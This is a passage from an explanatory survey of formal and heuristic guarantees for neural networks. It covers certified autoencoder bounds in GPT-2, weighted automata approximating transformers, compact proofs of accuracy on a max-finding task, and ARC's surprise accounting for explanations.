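| Synonyms for all content words | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Rephrased by a language model | 0.187 | 1.935 |

In all five models they tested, the mismatch grew in later layers. To reduce it, they retrained an autoencoder for layer 6 of the older model GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the verifier's region. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%, but the median bound was still about 50, even though the median box extended no more than 0.69 from its centre in any direction. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed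 its next-word prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym.

A box also contains points that no sentence produces, so a point found by a search may not be the hidden state of any real sentence. For example, one test sentence was a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. In the box for small changes to that sentence, such as "somebody" for "someone", a search found a point where all four biological features had dropped out of the eight strongest. The certified bounds hold for every point in the box, so they also hold for any real sentence whose hidden state is in it.

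Each of these certificates covers one layer and one sentence with its paraphrases. To cover a whole model, the possible outputs of each layer would have to fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about a fifth of the necessary size, and larger boxes make the bounds much worse. When Ladner and Althoff used the same box size for every sentence and increased it from 0.1 to 0.5 in each direction, the median bound for the original autoencoder rose from 320 to 51,200.

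### Weighted automata for simple transformers

We can also compare the probabilities that a whole model gives to different texts, instead of bounding the mismatch layer by layer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with weighted automata. Each transition in such an automaton has a numerical weight. To find the value of a sequence, we multiply the weights along each path that reads it and add the products. Systems with random choices are a special case of weighted automata.

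They construct an automaton for a transformer with a single attention layer, starting from a table of the model's outputs. The table has a row for each possible beginning of a sequence and a column for each possible ending, and each cell contains the model's output on the combined sequence. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest deterministic system has one state for each different row. A weighted automaton can add multiples of rows together, so it needs only as many states as there are linearly independent rows (rows that can't be produced by adding multiples of the others). In practice, the method stops at some maximum length and ignores small components of the table, so the automaton is only approximate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a maximum length of three already requires more than 10¹⁴ rows.

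Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test of whether an unknown model is close to a known automaton. They add up the differences between the probabilities that the two give to each text and ask whether the total is below ε. The test makes several assumptions:

- Someone has already specified the automaton for comparison.
- The tester can draw independent samples from the model.
- Under the automaton, texts beyond a certain length have a total probability below ε/3.

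The number of samples grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts up to that length, so it grows exponentially with the length. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on a real transformer.

The stated guarantee is also too strong. The test is supposed to accept with high probability whenever the total difference is below ε and reject whenever it is above ε. No fixed number of samples is enough for this, because models just above and just below the threshold can be almost indistinguishable. The proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a standard test that needs a gap between the two cases, such as accepting below ε/3 and rejecting above ε.

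Even a corrected test would prove much less than output-equivalence. With ε = 0.01, the model could put almost 0.5% of its probability on texts that the automaton never produces.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Another way to relax exact equivalence is to prove that a network is usually right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of proof to measure how much it helps to understand a network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

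The networks had all learned much the same method. They give each input number a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. They then copy the input numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number usually dominates.

Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. For some of the proofs, the table shows the average accuracy they guarantee and the number of arithmetic operations they take, which Gross and colleagues use as a measure of proof length.

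| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| A variant with a cruder bound on one small term | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because the network forms a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them would alone. If the network gives the correct output on the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also do so on the inputs with four.

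The third proof also uses the fact that the weights depend mainly on the size of the numbers. It groups together the numbers that are far enough below the largest and uses a worst-case bound for the group, instead of checking each number separately. Another variant also replaces the matrix that determines the weights with its strongest pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest of the matrix is small but not zero. Because this remainder is unexplained, the proof has to allow for the most harm it could do, which lowers the guarantee to 67.5%.

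These worst-case assumptions loosen the bound much more when errors pass through several calculations. The matrix is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each of these separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, if 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 100, but a proof that doesn't account for their signs has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for larger networks.

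The guarantee also differs in kind from exact equivalence, because it allows some wrong answers. A network with 99.92% accuracy gives about 13,000 wrong answers, so no valid certificate could show that it always outputs the largest number. The guarantee of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, which could include the inputs that matter most.

Later work has treated these proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four approaches to interpreting networks and consider compact proofs promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare explanations without proofs, by measuring the similarity of two networks' hidden states. In one experiment, their measure distinguished networks that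 sort a list from networks that count its elements, although all performed the same task with at least 96% accuracy. The measure therefore differs from output-equivalence, which ignores how a system arrives at its outputs.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, expects provable guarantees to be unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes estimates instead of worst-case bounds. A heuristic explanation assumes that the unexplained parts of a network have no special structure until someone finds some. Similarly, we can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the task of finding the largest number, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But it isn't a guarantee, and it can change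 when someone discovers a new pattern.

ARC compares explanations by adding two amounts of surprise, where an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The first is the number of bits needed to specify the choices in the explanation, and the second is how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves both use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. If we have no explanation and treat each output as a fair coin toss, these results have a total surprise of 256 bits.

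| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half also matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so the second row gives each output a 75% chance of being TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to give different outputs, which raises the chance to 78.125%. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits and barely lowers the total. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

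Only the last explanation is a proof. The others make the behaviour less surprising but don't rule out that some input produces FALSE. The earlier bit counts for exact certificates didn't need to include remaining surprise, because a valid certificate does rule this out.

An explanation can also score well despite an exception. Suppose we changed the circuit to output FALSE for exactly one input. An explanation that gave each output a 255/256 chance of being TRUE would leave only about 9.4 bits of surprise. That would still be a very good score, but the circuit would no longer be equivalent to one that always outputs TRUE.
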